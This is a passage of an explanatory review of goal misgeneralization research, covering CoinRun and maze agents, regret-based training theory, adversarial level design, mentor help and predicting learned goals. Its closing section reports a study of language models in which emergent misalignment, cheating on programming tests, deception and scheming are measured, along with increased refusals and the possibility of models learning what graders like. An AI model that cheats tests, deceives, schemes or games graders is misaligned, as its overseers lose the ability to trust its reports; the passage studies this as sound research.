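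The final version of the paper by Langosco and colleagues includes a formal way to draw the line, based on the probability of the path τ that an agent takes. One model, A, supposes that the agent pursues some goal, with occasional random errors, and averages over the possible goals. The other, D, supposes that the agent is a simple device, which reacts to what is directly in front of it according to a fixed rule, and averages over the possible rules. If both models are equally likely beforehand, then

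probability that the agent is goal-directed = A(τ) / (A(τ) + D(τ))

The researchers tested the formula on scripted paths in a 20-by-20 grid. Paths to the goal's former location and paths to its actual location both scored 0.9999, while paths that wandered at random until they met a memorized route scored about 0.07. The formula therefore separates competent pursuit of a goal from incompetence, but the tester has to check where a path ends to see which goal it led to. The researchers acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments and that a useful list of possible goals is hard to write down, so testers have to rely on the simpler checks for CoinRun itself.

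### Whether the examples were set up to fail

During training in CoinRun, the experimenters always put the coin at the end of the level, so critics can object that the agent had no way of knowing that its designers cared about the coin. Koch and colleagues acknowledge that expecting the agent to pick out the coin may seem unreasonable. They reply that this ambiguity is what makes the problem hard, and that more realistic environments probably contain many features that correlate with the reward during training but not afterwards.

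The objection is fair against any claim that agents tend to ignore clear evidence about their goal. It is weaker for the agents that saw the coin elsewhere in 2 percent of cases and still sometimes ran past it, and for the keys-and-chests agent, whose training rewarded chests but never keys.

A commenter on *more examples of goal misgeneralization*, a post accompanying the paper by Shah's team, asked whether the examples had needed much "coaxing". The reply, given from memory, was that the sphere-following agent had needed none, since the team found that failure in an existing agent. Other examples had taken work, including a gridworld where the agent had to collect apples while monsters chased it, and could pick up shields for protection. The researchers wanted an agent trained in short episodes, when monsters were nearly always around, to keep collecting shields in long episodes after the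 monsters were gone. At first it learned to run away from the monsters instead, so they made the monsters faster. In another version it moved almost at random, probably because apples and shields were too close together for planning to help much.

Some of these changes only made the agent competent enough for its goals to be tested. Speeding up the monsters also removed an alternative strategy and so steered the agent toward the proxy the researchers had in mind. The researchers also tried experiments they left out of the paper. In one, they suspected that a language model trained to summarize news might invent facts when it summarized essays that contained none. It sometimes did, but its behavior seemed more like a general malfunction than competent pursuit of a wrong goal.

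A commenter concluded that agents can stay surprisingly competent while pursuing the wrong thing, but that in most situations they don't. The reply agreed about the systems of the time but not about future ones, which were expected to be more general and more competent. That seems about right for the evidence from these games. It shows that the failure can happen and under what conditions, but not how often it would happen if experimenters weren't searching for it. Koch and colleagues partly addressed this by testing a CoinRun agent that other researchers had trained and published for a different purpose. In levels with the coin moved, it ran past the coin just as their own agent had. A study that fixes its training set-ups without selecting for failure gives better evidence of frequency, and *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has since compared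 more than 100 set-ups.

### Whether the learned behavior is a goal

Another commenter on the same post thought the examples were failures of capability, arguing that an agent will naturally fail if the environment suddenly changes and it has no way to learn. The CoinRun agents couldn't learn during the test, because their weights were frozen. But that doesn't explain why an agent that can cross a level full of monsters goes to the wall instead of the coin. The test measures what an agent learned in training, so an agent that can keep learning during the test would need a different test.

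A more basic objection is that "goal" is the wrong word for a tendency to move right. Koch and colleagues use the word following the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, in which a system has a goal if describing it as having one helps predict what it does. They exclude the goal of "doing whatever this policy does", which would fit any agent perfectly.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that even this claims too much, because goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. Whether a player wants to win a tennis match or to win it by a certain margin depends partly on how finely the observer chooses to describe goals, and behavioral measures build in such choices. CoinRun supports this to some extent, since the first paper described the agent's goal as reaching the end of the level, but the later test with the permeable wall showed that "move right"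 predicted its behavior better. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) says that experiments can in principle identify an agent's goal if the agent is a perfect maximizer, generalizes perfectly, and acts in environments that the observer can see completely and design at will. Generated levels give the tester control over the environment's design, but the agents tested in them do not maximize or generalize perfectly.

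Mini and colleagues' study of the maze agent suggests a more modest use of the word "goal". They used three distances to predict whether the agent would reach the cheese: the distance from the cheese to the top right corner, and the straight-line and path distances to the cheese from the point where the routes to the cheese and the corner split. The predictions were right in 82.4 percent of mazes, compared with 71.4 percent for always guessing that the agent would reach the cheese. Straight-line distance helped predict the outcome even after they accounted for path distance, as if seeing the cheese nearby triggered the pursuit.

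They also found that eleven of the 128 channels in one layer of the network tracked where the cheese was. When they replaced the values in these channels with values from a maze where the cheese was elsewhere, the agent's preferred move where the routes split changed in 40 percent of cases. When the new values came from a maze with the cheese in the same place, it changed in 11 percent. Raising one of the layer's 32,768 values was often enough to send the agent toward a chosen part of the maze.

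So the network had some internal mechanism for seeking cheese, even though it had become a standard example of an agent that ignores it. Mini and colleagues describe it as having several goals that depend on context. This gives testers a reason to record distances and layouts, and to report how often the agent reached the intended goal in each kind of level, before they say what the agent's goal is. For example, a courier robot might read nameplates in short corridors and follow red paint in long ones, and an average over all buildings would hide that difference.

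## Working out how many distinguishing situations training needs

In CoinRun, moving the coin in 2 percent of training levels removed most of the misgeneralization that Langosco and colleagues had found. It is hard to guess whether 2 percent would be enough in another environment. Abdel Sadek and colleagues study this question with mathematics and experiments in three small mazes, and test a way of training that can work with far fewer distinguishing situations.

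### What ordinary training can miss

Their theory treats training and deployment as two distributions over the same set of levels. A level is distinguishing by a margin C if an agent that perfectly pursues the proxy goal can lose more than C in true reward there. A share α of the training levels and a larger share β of the deployment levels are distinguishing by this margin, and the rest are non-distinguishing. The worrying case is when α is close to 0 and β is close to 1.

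Let V(π; θ) be the expected return of policy π in level θ under the intended goal, on a scale from 0 to 1. Regret is how far the policy falls short of the best possible one in the same level:

G(π; θ) = (highest possible V in level θ) − V(π; θ)

For a whole distribution, return and regret are averages over its levels.

Ordinary training rarely finds the best policy, so the theory assumes only that training ends with a policy whose average return over the training distribution is within ε of the best. The theorem for this case is that if α ≤ ε, at least one such policy pursues the proxy goal perfectly in deployment and falls short of the best possible return there by more than βC.

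The proof constructs such a policy, which always pursues the proxy goal and loses more than C in each distinguishing level. It loses nothing in non-distinguishing levels. Because returns run from 0 to 1, it can lose at most 1 in a distinguishing level, so its average loss in training is at most α and therefore at most ε. In deployment, a share β of the levels are distinguishing, so its average loss is more than βC.

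Suppose 1 percent of the courier's training buildings are distinguishing. A robot that always goes to the red door loses at most 0.01 × 1 = 0.01 per parcel in training. If the training procedure allows a shortfall of 0.02, it cannot rule this robot out. If every building in deployment is distinguishing and the robot goes to the wrong door in all of them, it loses 1 × 1 = 1 per parcel, so it never delivers one correctly. A robot that gets 40 percent of the parcels in such buildings right by accident would lose 0.006 in training and 0.6 in deployment. In both cases the loss grows by a factor of β/α, here 100.

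The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of the share of distinguishing levels a designer needs. To exclude a policy that loses L on average in those levels, the share α must be greater than ε/L. With a tolerance ε of 0.02, the share must exceed 2 percent to exclude a robot that gets every distinguishing building wrong, and 20 percent to exclude one that gets a tenth of them wrong. A share just above 2 percent therefore excludes only the most consistent proxy-seekers. Even at 5 percent, a robot that follows red paint in a third of the distinguishing buildings loses only about 0.017, which is within the tolerance. Mixed policies like this are realistic, since the maze agent that Mini and colleagues studied went for the cheese in some layouts and the corner in others.

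The theorem shows that a bad policy can pass, but whether training produces one depends on which goal is easier for the network to learn. Abdel Sadek and colleagues deliberately leave this out of the theory. Designers also seldom know their ε, because measuring it requires knowing the best possible return.

### Training against the worst case

A failure that occurs in one level out of a hundred barely shows in an average over training levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore consider minimax expected regret instead. For each policy, an adversary picks the distribution of levels in which the policy's average regret is highest, and the goal of training is to find the policy that minimizes this worst case. The adversary would give the red-door robot only buildings where the red door is the wrong one.

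The corresponding theorem is that if a policy's worst-case regret is within ε of the smallest achievable, its return in deployment is within ε of the best possible. This holds for any proxy goal and any β.

If a policy can observe the whole level, then some policy plays every level perfectly, so the smallest achievable worst-case regret is 0. A policy within ε of that has an average regret of at most ε under every distribution of levels, including the deployment distribution. With a tolerance of 0.02, the red-door robot fails because its worst-case regret is 1. Any robot that passes loses at most 0.02 per parcel on average, even if every building in deployment is distinguishing. Conversely, this objective accepts any policy that comes within ε of the best under every distribution. If the adversary falls short of the true worst case by η, the guarantee weakens only to ε + η.

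The guarantee weakens much more when the agent cannot observe everything that matters. Suppose two buildings look identical from the mailroom, but the left lift goes to the correct floor in one and the right lift does in the other, and the robot gets only one try. If it always goes left, its regret is 1 in one of the buildings, and if it tosses a coin, its regret is 0.5 in both. No policy can bring the worst case below 0.5. By this standard, a robot that follows red paint is therefore as good as any other, even though it loses 0.5 per parcel in completely different buildings where it could have lost nothing.

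In *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024) describe how this makes learning stagnate. Once the agent reaches the bound on its regret in all levels, the adversary offers only levels where regret cannot fall further. They refine the objective to address this, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues expect a similar refinement to repair the guarantee.

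Regret alone also doesn't show whether the agent does harm. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* that comparing performance with the best possible can't separate merely suboptimal results from damaging ones. They propose comparing it with what would happen if nobody deployed the agent. If human couriers already deliver 90 percent of the parcels correctly, a robot with a regret of 0.05 improves on them, while one with a regret of 0.3 makes things worse.

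### Three mazes and their thresholds

To see how large α has to be in practice, Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained a mouse in three kinds of maze, each 13 by 13 squares with random walls. In two of them, the mouse earned reward for reaching a piece of cheese. The proxy goal was going to the top left corner in one and going to a dish in the other. Touching the dish ended the episode, so a mouse that went there first could no longer get the cheese. In the third kind, the mouse earned reward for opening chests, each of which used up a key, and the proxy goal was collecting keys.

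The ordinary training method was domain randomization, which generates new random levels from a fixed distribution throughout training. The researchers varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from 0.001 percent to 10 percent, with 0 and 100 percent for comparison, and tested each mouse in 256 distinguishing levels.

| Maze | Most training levels | Distinguishing levels | Share that domain randomization needed |
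|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Cheese in the top left corner | Cheese anywhere | About 10 percent |
| Cheese on a dish | Cheese and dish together | Cheese and dish in separate places | About 1 percent |
| Keys and chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | About 10 percent |

Below these shares, the mice misgeneralized. They still did well in ordinary levels, and in distinguishing levels they reached the corner or the dish more often as they got the cheese less often, so they could still navigate. In the keys maze, the researchers counted the keys the mouse carried, because more than three are useless when there are only three chests.

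These shares amount to a large number of levels. Training in the two cheese mazes ran for 200 million steps, or roughly 1.6 million generated levels with the paper's settings. Ten percent of that is about 160,000 distinguishing levels, and 1 percent is about 16,000.

The thresholds also depend on details that have little to do with the task. In the dish maze, the researchers deliberately repeated the dish's position in six channels of the mouse's input and gave the cheese's position in only one, so that the mouse would be more likely to learn to pursue the dish. With one channel for each, domain randomization was fairly robust even at small shares of distinguishing situations, but it became less robust as they added channels for the dish. The 1 percent in the table therefore partly reflects how conspicuous the dish was. Similarly, a brighter red might raise the share of unusual buildings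 the courier needs in training.

Longer training helped a little. In the dish maze with 0.1 percent distinguishing levels, agents trained with domain randomization gradually stopped misgeneralizing when training continued past the usual 200 million steps. This fits the theory, because more training should reduce ε. With smaller shares of distinguishing levels, longer training helped less, and 1.5 billion steps of domain randomization achieved less than most of the adversarial methods did in 200 million.

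So a designer should not reuse the 10 percent, the 1 percent or CoinRun's 2 percent in a new environment. Finding the threshold there requires training several agents with different shares of distinguishing situations, and the result holds only for that training length and kind of input.

### How an adversary finds the rare levels

The adversarial methods belong to unsupervised environment design, in which a program chooses training levels based on the agent's performance. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested two of these methods.

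Robust prioritized level replay keeps a store of the 4,096 levels with the highest estimated regret for the mouse. Part of the time, it draws new levels from the training distribution and estimates the mouse's regret in them without training on them. The rest of the time, it trains the mouse on stored levels and updates their estimates. A mouse that always runs to the corner has almost no regret when the cheese is there and a lot when it is somewhere else, so the store fills with levels where the cheese is outside the corner, and the mouse has to learn to look for it.

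The other method, ACCEL, does the same but also makes altered copies of the levels it trains on. In the main experiments, it could move walls, the mouse's starting position and, in the third maze, individual keys and chests. These changes could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one, but they could turn one distinguishing level into hundreds of similar ones.

With the cheese in the corner, every adversarial method generalized correctly when distinguishing levels made up 1 percent of the generator's levels, while domain randomization failed. ACCEL with exact regret values was robust in all three mazes at every share above zero, down to one level in 100,000. At that share, the generator would supply only about 16 distinguishing levels over all of training in a cheese maze. The mouse trained on far more than 16 because ACCEL kept copying them, so nobody had to provide the extra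 levels. This is encouraging for a designer who can come up with only a few unusual situations, if a program can vary them. However, when the researchers mapped the mice's success by cheese position, they found that some methods left blind spots where the trained mouse still failed to get the cheese.

When the share of distinguishing levels is exactly zero, the adversary has none to find or copy, and both methods fail. In another experiment, the researchers let ACCEL's edits move the cheese to a random square, and ACCEL then prevented misgeneralization even when the starting distribution had no distinguishing levels. The designers didn't have to know that the mouse would learn to go to the corner, but they did have to let the editing program change the right feature. A simulator that can move walls but not repaint doors would not help with the courier. The adversarial methods also took nearly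 twice as much computing time, around 80 minutes per run instead of 40 in the cheese mazes.

Having the adversary pick the levels with the lowest return doesn't require knowing the best possible return, but it worked badly. For most training shares, about 80 percent of the levels in the adversary's store were mazes in which walls cut the mouse off from the cheese, compared with about 18 percent of ordinary generated levels. The mice did not even learn to handle ordinary levels. An impossible maze has the lowest possible return but no regret, since no policy could do better in it.

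### Poor estimates of regret

Computing regret exactly requires the best possible return in each level. For the cheese, a shortest-path algorithm finds it. For keys and chests, the researchers had a program compare 21,600 collection orders in every level. Nobody could calculate the best possible return for a robot in a busy office building, so they also tested estimating regret as the highest return the mouse has ever achieved in a level minus the average return of its current policy. This estimate works anywhere.

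This estimate is too low in levels where the mouse has never done well. Suppose a level has three keys and ten chests, and the mouse usually opens two chests but once opened three by luck, which is the most the keys allow. The estimated regret is 1, which is correct. In another level, with ten keys and three chests, the mouse usually opens one chest before time runs out and has never opened more. The true regret is 2 if we ignore discounting, but the estimate is 0. The adversary then keeps the first level and discards the second, although the second is where the mouse has something to learn about keys.

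Abdel Sadek and colleagues think something like this happened in the keys maze, because an agent is unlikely to get a high return by chance when chests are scarce. ACCEL with estimated regret did worse there than domain randomization. Copying levels seems to have hurt its performance further, since it copied the wrong ones. With exact regret, ACCEL did well in the same maze.

In *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) found a similar weakness in mazes where the agent sometimes has to fetch a key to open a locked door. Few random levels need the key, and these are the hardest. Level replay performed extremely poorly when it estimated regret from the highest return so far. It performed best among the existing methods they compared when it used a new estimate, which is based on points in a run where the critic predicted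 more reward than the agent went on to get.

Better estimates of this kind might also lower the thresholds for misgeneralization, but Mead and colleagues measured whether agents could solve the mazes, not which goal they pursued. Their estimate relies on the critic, which could be a problem because the CoinRun critic's value estimates didn't depend on the coin. The estimate also gives a score of zero to any level the agent has never solved, to avoid wasting time on impossible ones. This could make the adversary discard the levels it needs, because a mouse that always runs to the corner never solves the levels with cheese elsewhere.

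### Asking an expert

Both the theorem about worst-case regret and the experiments assume that training can reach distinguishing levels and that the reward is correct in them. Designers do not need to know the proxy goal or identify these levels themselves. But suppose the courier's counter is wrong in a few unusual buildings, where it credits parcels left at reception. A robot that delivers correctly would then have high measured regret in those buildings, so the adversary would keep choosing them and training would remove the correct behavior. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that rewards may well be wrong in rare cases and leave the problem to later work.

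If training cannot include distinguishing situations, the agent might still recognize them in deployment and ask for help. This requires no reward in the new setting, but it does require someone who knows what to do there. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tested this approach in CoinRun. They trained one agent in the usual way and an expert agent in levels with the coin in random places. At any step, the first agent could ask the expert to choose its action. The researchers compared rules for when to ask, testing each over 1,000 levels, and measured how the agent's success varied with the share of steps on which it asked.

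Five of the rules had the agent ask for help when it was unsure which action to take. All five did better than no help, even when the agent asked very rarely. But it asked mostly at the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin, and rarely when it met the coin in an unfamiliar place. Asking this late still works reasonably well in a game, but it would be useless for an action that nobody can undo.

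Two other rules used a program that detects unusual observations. The better one, which examined the agent's internal representation of the scene, did about as well as asking for help at random moments. Random asking clearly beat all five rules based on uncertainty, probably because it gets the agent some help early in the level, when the expert can still steer it toward the coin.

To find out how much better a rule could be, the researchers trained two more rules directly in the test levels, which a real designer could not do. Both far outperformed every other rule. The rule using the raw image triggered requests on 11.4 percent of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The rule using only the first agent's internal representation triggered them less often with the coin present (6.1 percent) than without it (13.4 percent), mostly near ledges. Trinh and colleagues conclude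 that the agent's representation doesn't contain the coin. If that is right, no rule based only on the agent's own state can detect that the coin has moved. The maze agent did track its cheese internally, perhaps because the cheese had moved around a little during training.

*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh et al., 2025) extended the comparison to 23 methods in 19 environments, including robot manipulation, and let the agent take back control as well as give it up. No method came first in more than 3 environments, and random asking beat more sophisticated methods in several. In 10 environments, a rule with access to the expert and the test levels during its training did substantially better than the best practical rule. Many of these tests made the task harder, with larger mazes for example, without separating two goals, so the results are better evidence about when to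 ask for help in general than about misgeneralization. Anyone who proposes a sophisticated rule for asking should at least compare it with random asking at the same rate.

### Feedback from a language model

Designers can sometimes put the agent into distinguishing situations but have no reward there. Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, used a language model, GPT-4 Turbo, to supply the missing reward in the Procgen maze game. In training, they placed the cheese somewhere in a region at the top right and varied the region's size from one square upward.

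Two thirds of the way through training, the researchers paused, showed GPT-4 some of the agent's runs and a description of the task, and asked how the goal might fail to generalize. In 80 percent of queries, GPT-4 pointed out that the cheese and its location always went together. This result is less impressive than it sounds, because in the reply printed in the paper, the location of the cheese is one of eight fairly generic possibilities, and the researchers, who knew the answer, followed up only that one.

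They then ran the agent in mazes where the cheese could be anywhere and had GPT-4 pick the better run in each of 1,800 pairs. They trained a reward model on these choices and used it as the reward for the rest of the agent's training, which took place in the original mazes.

For 7 of the 10 region sizes, the agent did better than one trained on the game's own reward, and for the other 3 it did about equally well. The improvement was greatest for size 4. The paper describes only one agent of each kind per setting, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

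GPT-4 was much better at judging paths through a maze than at finding them. It could tell whether a path reached the cheese 77 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing, but it solved only 10 percent of mazes itself, and none that needed more than three moves. Both figures would probably be much higher with a current model. The gap supports the assumption of Leike and colleagues that outcomes are easier to evaluate than to produce, at least in mazes.

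With a region of size 1, the feedback did not help. The reward model may have learned to penalize runs that ignored the cheese, but the agent went back to mazes where the cheese was always in the corner, so it never made that mistake there. A courier company should expect the same result if it collects excellent feedback on deliveries to blue doors and then resumes training in buildings where the addressed door is always red.

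## Predicting from training history which goal carries over

Suppose a courier robot is trained in buildings where the addressed door is always red. It could learn to find the right nameplate or to head for red paint, and accurate reward cannot determine which, because both goals earn 1.00 per parcel. Something else determines which goal the robot learns, and a company that understood it could predict what the robot will do in a building with blue doors before sending it there.

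### What reward leaves open

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls a training environment ambiguous between two goals if they have exactly the same best policies in every training distribution. The paper proves that, in such an environment, a training method that may return any agent that is optimal in training may return one that pursues the wrong goal elsewhere, because that agent is optimal in training too. This holds even if training is perfect, whereas the theorem of Abdel Sadek and colleagues relied on training stopping a little short of the best policy. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, describe a similar limit for rewards learned from demonstrations or comparisons: several reward functions can fit even unlimited data equally well.

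Real training methods, though, are more likely to produce some of the optimal agents than others, because a network learns some features sooner, starts from random weights, and may keep behaviors from earlier training.

An early study of such tie-breakers, *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023), followed up the maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues. In that experiment, an agent trained to reach a yellow line usually chose a yellow gem over a red line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek noticed that shrinking the game's image for the agent had made lines invisible about half the time, but gems only about a fifth. They built a simpler maze without this flaw and trained over 1,000 agents. In one experiment, 100 agents differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights and the training levels. Most still preferred the yellow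 gem to a red line, but when the line was green, many chose the line and others the gem.

The likely reason is that the agents received images as separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow appears in both red and green. An agent that had learned to find the line in the red channel could hardly see a green line, so it went to the yellow gem. An agent that relied on the green channel could see both objects and tended to pick the line. Either channel worked in training, and the choice between them was arbitrary. Among 512 agents trained on a white line, a few had preferences that no other agent shared. The behavior of a single trained agent may therefore reflect its random seed more than the training method.

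### Twelve objects and two stages of training

Many systems train in several stages, so earlier goals can influence later ones. Brown and Young's *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* tests this in random 8-by-8 mazes. Each maze contains one of twelve possible goal objects, which vary in color (black, red or blue) and shape (cross, diamond, plus or ring). The agent sees the maze as an image, earns 1 for reaching the object and loses 0.1 for every other step.

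Twelve agents each trained on one object for 3 million steps. Copies of each agent then trained for another 3 million steps, each copy on one of the eight red or black objects, which gave 96 two-stage agents and 108 agents in all. The second stage left out blue objects because they would have mirrored the red ones. For the later modeling, another 190 agents trained with a distractor (an extra object that earned no reward) in at least some of their mazes, which brought the total to 298.

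For the test, Brown and Young added a fourth color and two new shapes, making 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. They put every agent in 100 mazes with each pair and recorded which object it reached first, or whether it reached neither within 200 steps. In most pairs, the agent had trained on neither object. An agent trained on red crosses might have to choose between a red ring and a blue cross. Its training reward did not determine which was right, so neither choice counts as a mistake, and the test measures which part of the old goal carries over.

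The choices could have been erratic. To check, the researchers gave each object a score for each agent, using the Elo system that ranks chess players. The predicted probability that the agent picks object A over object B is

1 / (1 + 10^(−(score of A − score of B)/400))

so a lead of 200 points means A should win about 76 percent of the time. They fitted the scores on three quarters of an agent's pairs and predicted the rest. Leaving out near-ties, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often in 89.73 percent of the held-out pairs.

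This shows that one ranking summarizes most of an agent's choices. If an agent preferred rings to crosses, crosses to diamonds and diamonds to rings, no set of scores could predict its choices this well. Training didn't require this consistency, since the agents had never had to choose between two rewarded objects. But consistency isn't evidence of planning, because an agent that drifts toward whatever looks most like a cross would also produce a consistent ranking.

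### Salience, persistence and blocking

The rankings depended on what the agents had trained on, but some features carried over more strongly than others. Shape usually mattered more than color. Crosses had the strongest effect, and black, which was also the color of the maze walls, had the weakest. An agent trained on a red cross preferred crosses to red things, but one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red things and only weakly preferred diamonds. The advantage of shape over color is therefore only a tendency even in this maze, and Langosco and colleagues' agents had mostly followed color. A company would have to measure which features its own robot responds to most strongly, given its network and camera.

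Values from the first stage also persisted. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then a red cross still had a strong preference for blue things and diamonds, compared with an agent trained only on the red cross. The two-stage agents as a group showed the same pattern.

When the two goals shared a feature, agents that already valued that feature learned less about the new goal's other feature. An agent that trained on a red diamond and then a red cross came to value red even more, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained on the red cross alone. It already went to red things when the second stage began, so it was earning reward and had little to gain from learning about crosses. This is similar to an effect in animal learning that psychologists call blocking. Some of the training curves fit this explanation, because performance usually dropped when the goal changed but sometimes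 didn't if the agent already pursued a feature of the new goal.

Blocking makes the order of training matter. Reversing the two stages could change an agent's final values considerably if the goals shared a feature, but had no strong effect if they did not. If the same holds for courier robots, one that first trains in buildings where red paint marks the right door may learn little about nameplates later, in buildings where paint and nameplate both mark it. Training it first in buildings where every door is grey would force it to read nameplates before it saw red paint.

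### Latent policy gradients step by step

Brown and Young turned these patterns into a method they call latent policy gradients, which predicts an agent's choices from its training history. It simulates how training would change ten latent variables, as many as there are colors and shapes, rather than the network's 4.8 million weights.

The latent variables form a list w. A saliency matrix S converts them into a value for each feature, and the value v of an object is the sum of the values of its color and shape. S allows some features to gain value faster than others, and allows training on one feature to raise or lower the value of another, an effect the researchers had seen in the agents.

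Values then determine choices. In a maze with only the goal object, the predicted probability of reaching it is

p = eᵛ / (1 + eᵛ)

With two objects, the probability of choosing either one is its eᵛ divided by 1 plus the sum of both objects' eᵛ values, where the 1 stands for reaching neither.

To simulate a training stage, the method adjusts w in 100 small steps, each in the direction that most increases

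J = p + τ × h(p), where h(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

The first term rewards reaching the goal. The second is an entropy term, which is largest when p is one half and so favors some randomness. It also stops the value of the goal, v, at 1/τ, when v could otherwise grow forever. The fitted τ was 0.698, so v stops at about 1.43 and p at about 0.81. The next stage starts from the final w, which is how the method accounts for earlier training.

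A simplified example shows where persistence and blocking come from. Suppose all features are equally salient and start at 0, and training stops when an object's value reaches 1.4. Training on a red diamond gives red and diamond 0.7 each. If the agent then trains on a red cross, red already supplies 0.7, so red and cross split the remaining 0.7 equally. Red ends at 1.05 and cross at 0.35, while diamond stays at 0.7 because the second stage doesn't affect it. The agent now prefers a blue diamond to a blue cross, even though it last trained on a cross. In the opposite order, cross would end at 0.7 and diamond at 0.35. If the agent instead trains on a blue diamond and a red cross, which share no features, all four features end at 0.7 in either order.

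A feature's share of the increase depends on its salience. With the fitted S, training on a red cross gives about two thirds of the increase to cross and one third to red, while training on a red diamond gives about 56 percent to red. These splits match how the two agents behaved.

When a maze contains a distractor, the simulated training raises the value of the goal's features and lowers the value of the distractor's. If the goal is a red cross and the distractor is a red ring, the value of red is both raised and lowered, so most of the gain goes to cross. In the terms used for the mouse and its cheese, such a maze is a distinguishing situation for the proxy goal "go to red things".

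### How well the method predicts new histories

The method has 57 adjustable numbers shared by all the agents: 55 in S, plus τ and a common starting value for w. Brown and Young fitted them on some training histories, then predicted the choices of agents with other histories. The table gives the average mismatch between predicted and observed choices, measured as KL divergence, which is 0 for a perfect prediction.

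| Method | Held-out quarter of histories | Two-stage histories, fitted on one-stage ones | Histories with distractors, fitted on ones without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent policy gradients | 0.153 | 0.185 | 0.154 |
| Same, but ignoring the order of stages | 0.155 | 0.202 | 0.158 |
| Same, but using only the last stage | 0.207 | 0.264 | 0.190 |
| All outcomes equally likely | 0.368 | 0.378 | 0.366 |

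The middle column is the most impressive result, because the method had never been fitted to an agent with a second stage. Scores fitted directly to each agent's choices reduced the mismatch to 0.092, so the method could still improve. When fitted to all the data, the method correctly predicted the more popular object in 88 percent of clear cases, or 79 percent if the count excludes episodes where the agent reached neither object.

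Predictions are clearly worse when they use only the last training stage, so the earlier stages matter. Knowing the order of the stages helps surprisingly little. The choice of goals may partly explain this. Blocking should make order matter when the two goals share exactly one feature, but they do so in only 40 of the 96 two-stage histories without distractors. Brown and Young add that their method may not yet capture order effects fully.

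Each agent had just one random seed. The researchers argue that the many similar histories partly make up for this, but the outliers that Ramanauskas and Şimşek found are a reason to expect occasional surprises. All the agents also had the same kind of network and learning algorithm, and their goals could be neatly separated into a color and a shape. To use the method on couriers, a company would need a list of the features its robot might learn to pursue, and enough trained robots to fit S. The list may be harder to get, since nobody would include a feature they hadn't noticed.

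### Training a language model for good conduct

Nobody has such a list for a language model, but researchers can still ask whether what it learns in one domain carries over to others. Earlier work found that models trained on something narrow, such as writing insecure code, sometimes give harmful advice or deceive people in unrelated settings, which researchers call emergent misalignment. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) tested whether good behavior spreads the same way.

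One experiment covered 15 traits, including truthfulness, openness to correction and planning for what could go wrong. A language model wrote realistic conversations to test these traits in 12 domains. In one conversation, a director wants brighter status lights on 620 warehouse robots before a tour that starts in 50 minutes, but changing the lights means updating the firmware while most of the robots are working. The reward favored answers that avoided a fleet-wide update. The conversations made up 5 percent of one model's reinforcement learning data, and the other 95 percent was standard. A baseline model had the same starting point and the same amount of compute, but trained only on standard data.

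The trained model did better than the baseline on 44 of 53 evaluations that the team had not built from the trait data. Across all 53, it scored 9.1 percentage points higher on average. The improvement was statistically significant on 30 evaluations, and the model did significantly worse on 3.

In a stricter test, the special 5 percent consisted only of health conversations. This model beat the baseline on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health, 14 of them significantly, and did significantly worse on one. On programming tasks that a model could pass only by cheating, its score for not cheating rose from 0.136 to 0.400. It gained 3.7 points on a general misalignment test, which could be chance. Jagadeesh and colleagues write on OpenAI's alignment blog that the spread from health to other domains surprised them at first.

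A control experiment shows how much the reward mattered. A second model was trained on the same conversations but rewarded for general helpfulness and following instructions. It did not improve significantly on any of ten representative evaluations, whereas the model rewarded for the traits improved on seven. The conversations were written so that general helpfulness was not enough. Unlike in an ambiguous maze, rewards could therefore separate the goal of pleasing the user from others, such as telling the truth.

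### What could explain the gains

The trained model also refused more often, in 23.9 percent of responses on the alignment evaluations compared with 13.2 percent for the baseline. In everyday chats, refusals rose from 1.5 to 2.7 percent. To see whether the extra refusals explained the gains, Jagadeesh and colleagues compared the models only on questions that both had answered. The trained model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations, by an average of 0.110 on a scale from 0 to 1.

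That average somewhat overstates the result, because seven of the 20 evaluations test the trained traits themselves. The other 13 show an average gain of about 0.06. The difference nearly disappears on two important ones, deception in the model's written reasoning (−0.003) and scheming (+0.002). The gain in avoiding cheating on programming tasks remains large, at 0.218. So refusals don't explain the whole effect, but they may explain most of it for some kinds of deception.

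Another possibility is that the model had become better at recognizing tests. On 16 evaluations built from real user traffic, it beat the baseline on 14, but by only 3.6 points on average. The gains therefore probably don't come only from artificial-looking tests. But the model was rewarded by graders in many settings, so it may have learned what graders like, which would also look like good conduct on graded evaluations. The error bars cover variation between test samples but not between repeated training runs, which matters because changing the seed affected the results in the mazes.

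The trained model's good behavior was also harder to undo. When a prompt told the models to give bad medical advice, the baseline's average score on five health evaluations fell from 0.395 to 0.144, and the trained model's from 0.455 to 0.336. In another test, the team fine-tuned models on bad medical advice. On three broader alignment evaluations, the trained model's scores then fell by 0.07 to 0.16, and the comparison model's by 0.27 to 0.46. But that comparison model had had no reinforcement learning, and Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that reinforcement learning of any kind might have made the behavior harder to dislodge.

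### Do mazes and language models agree?

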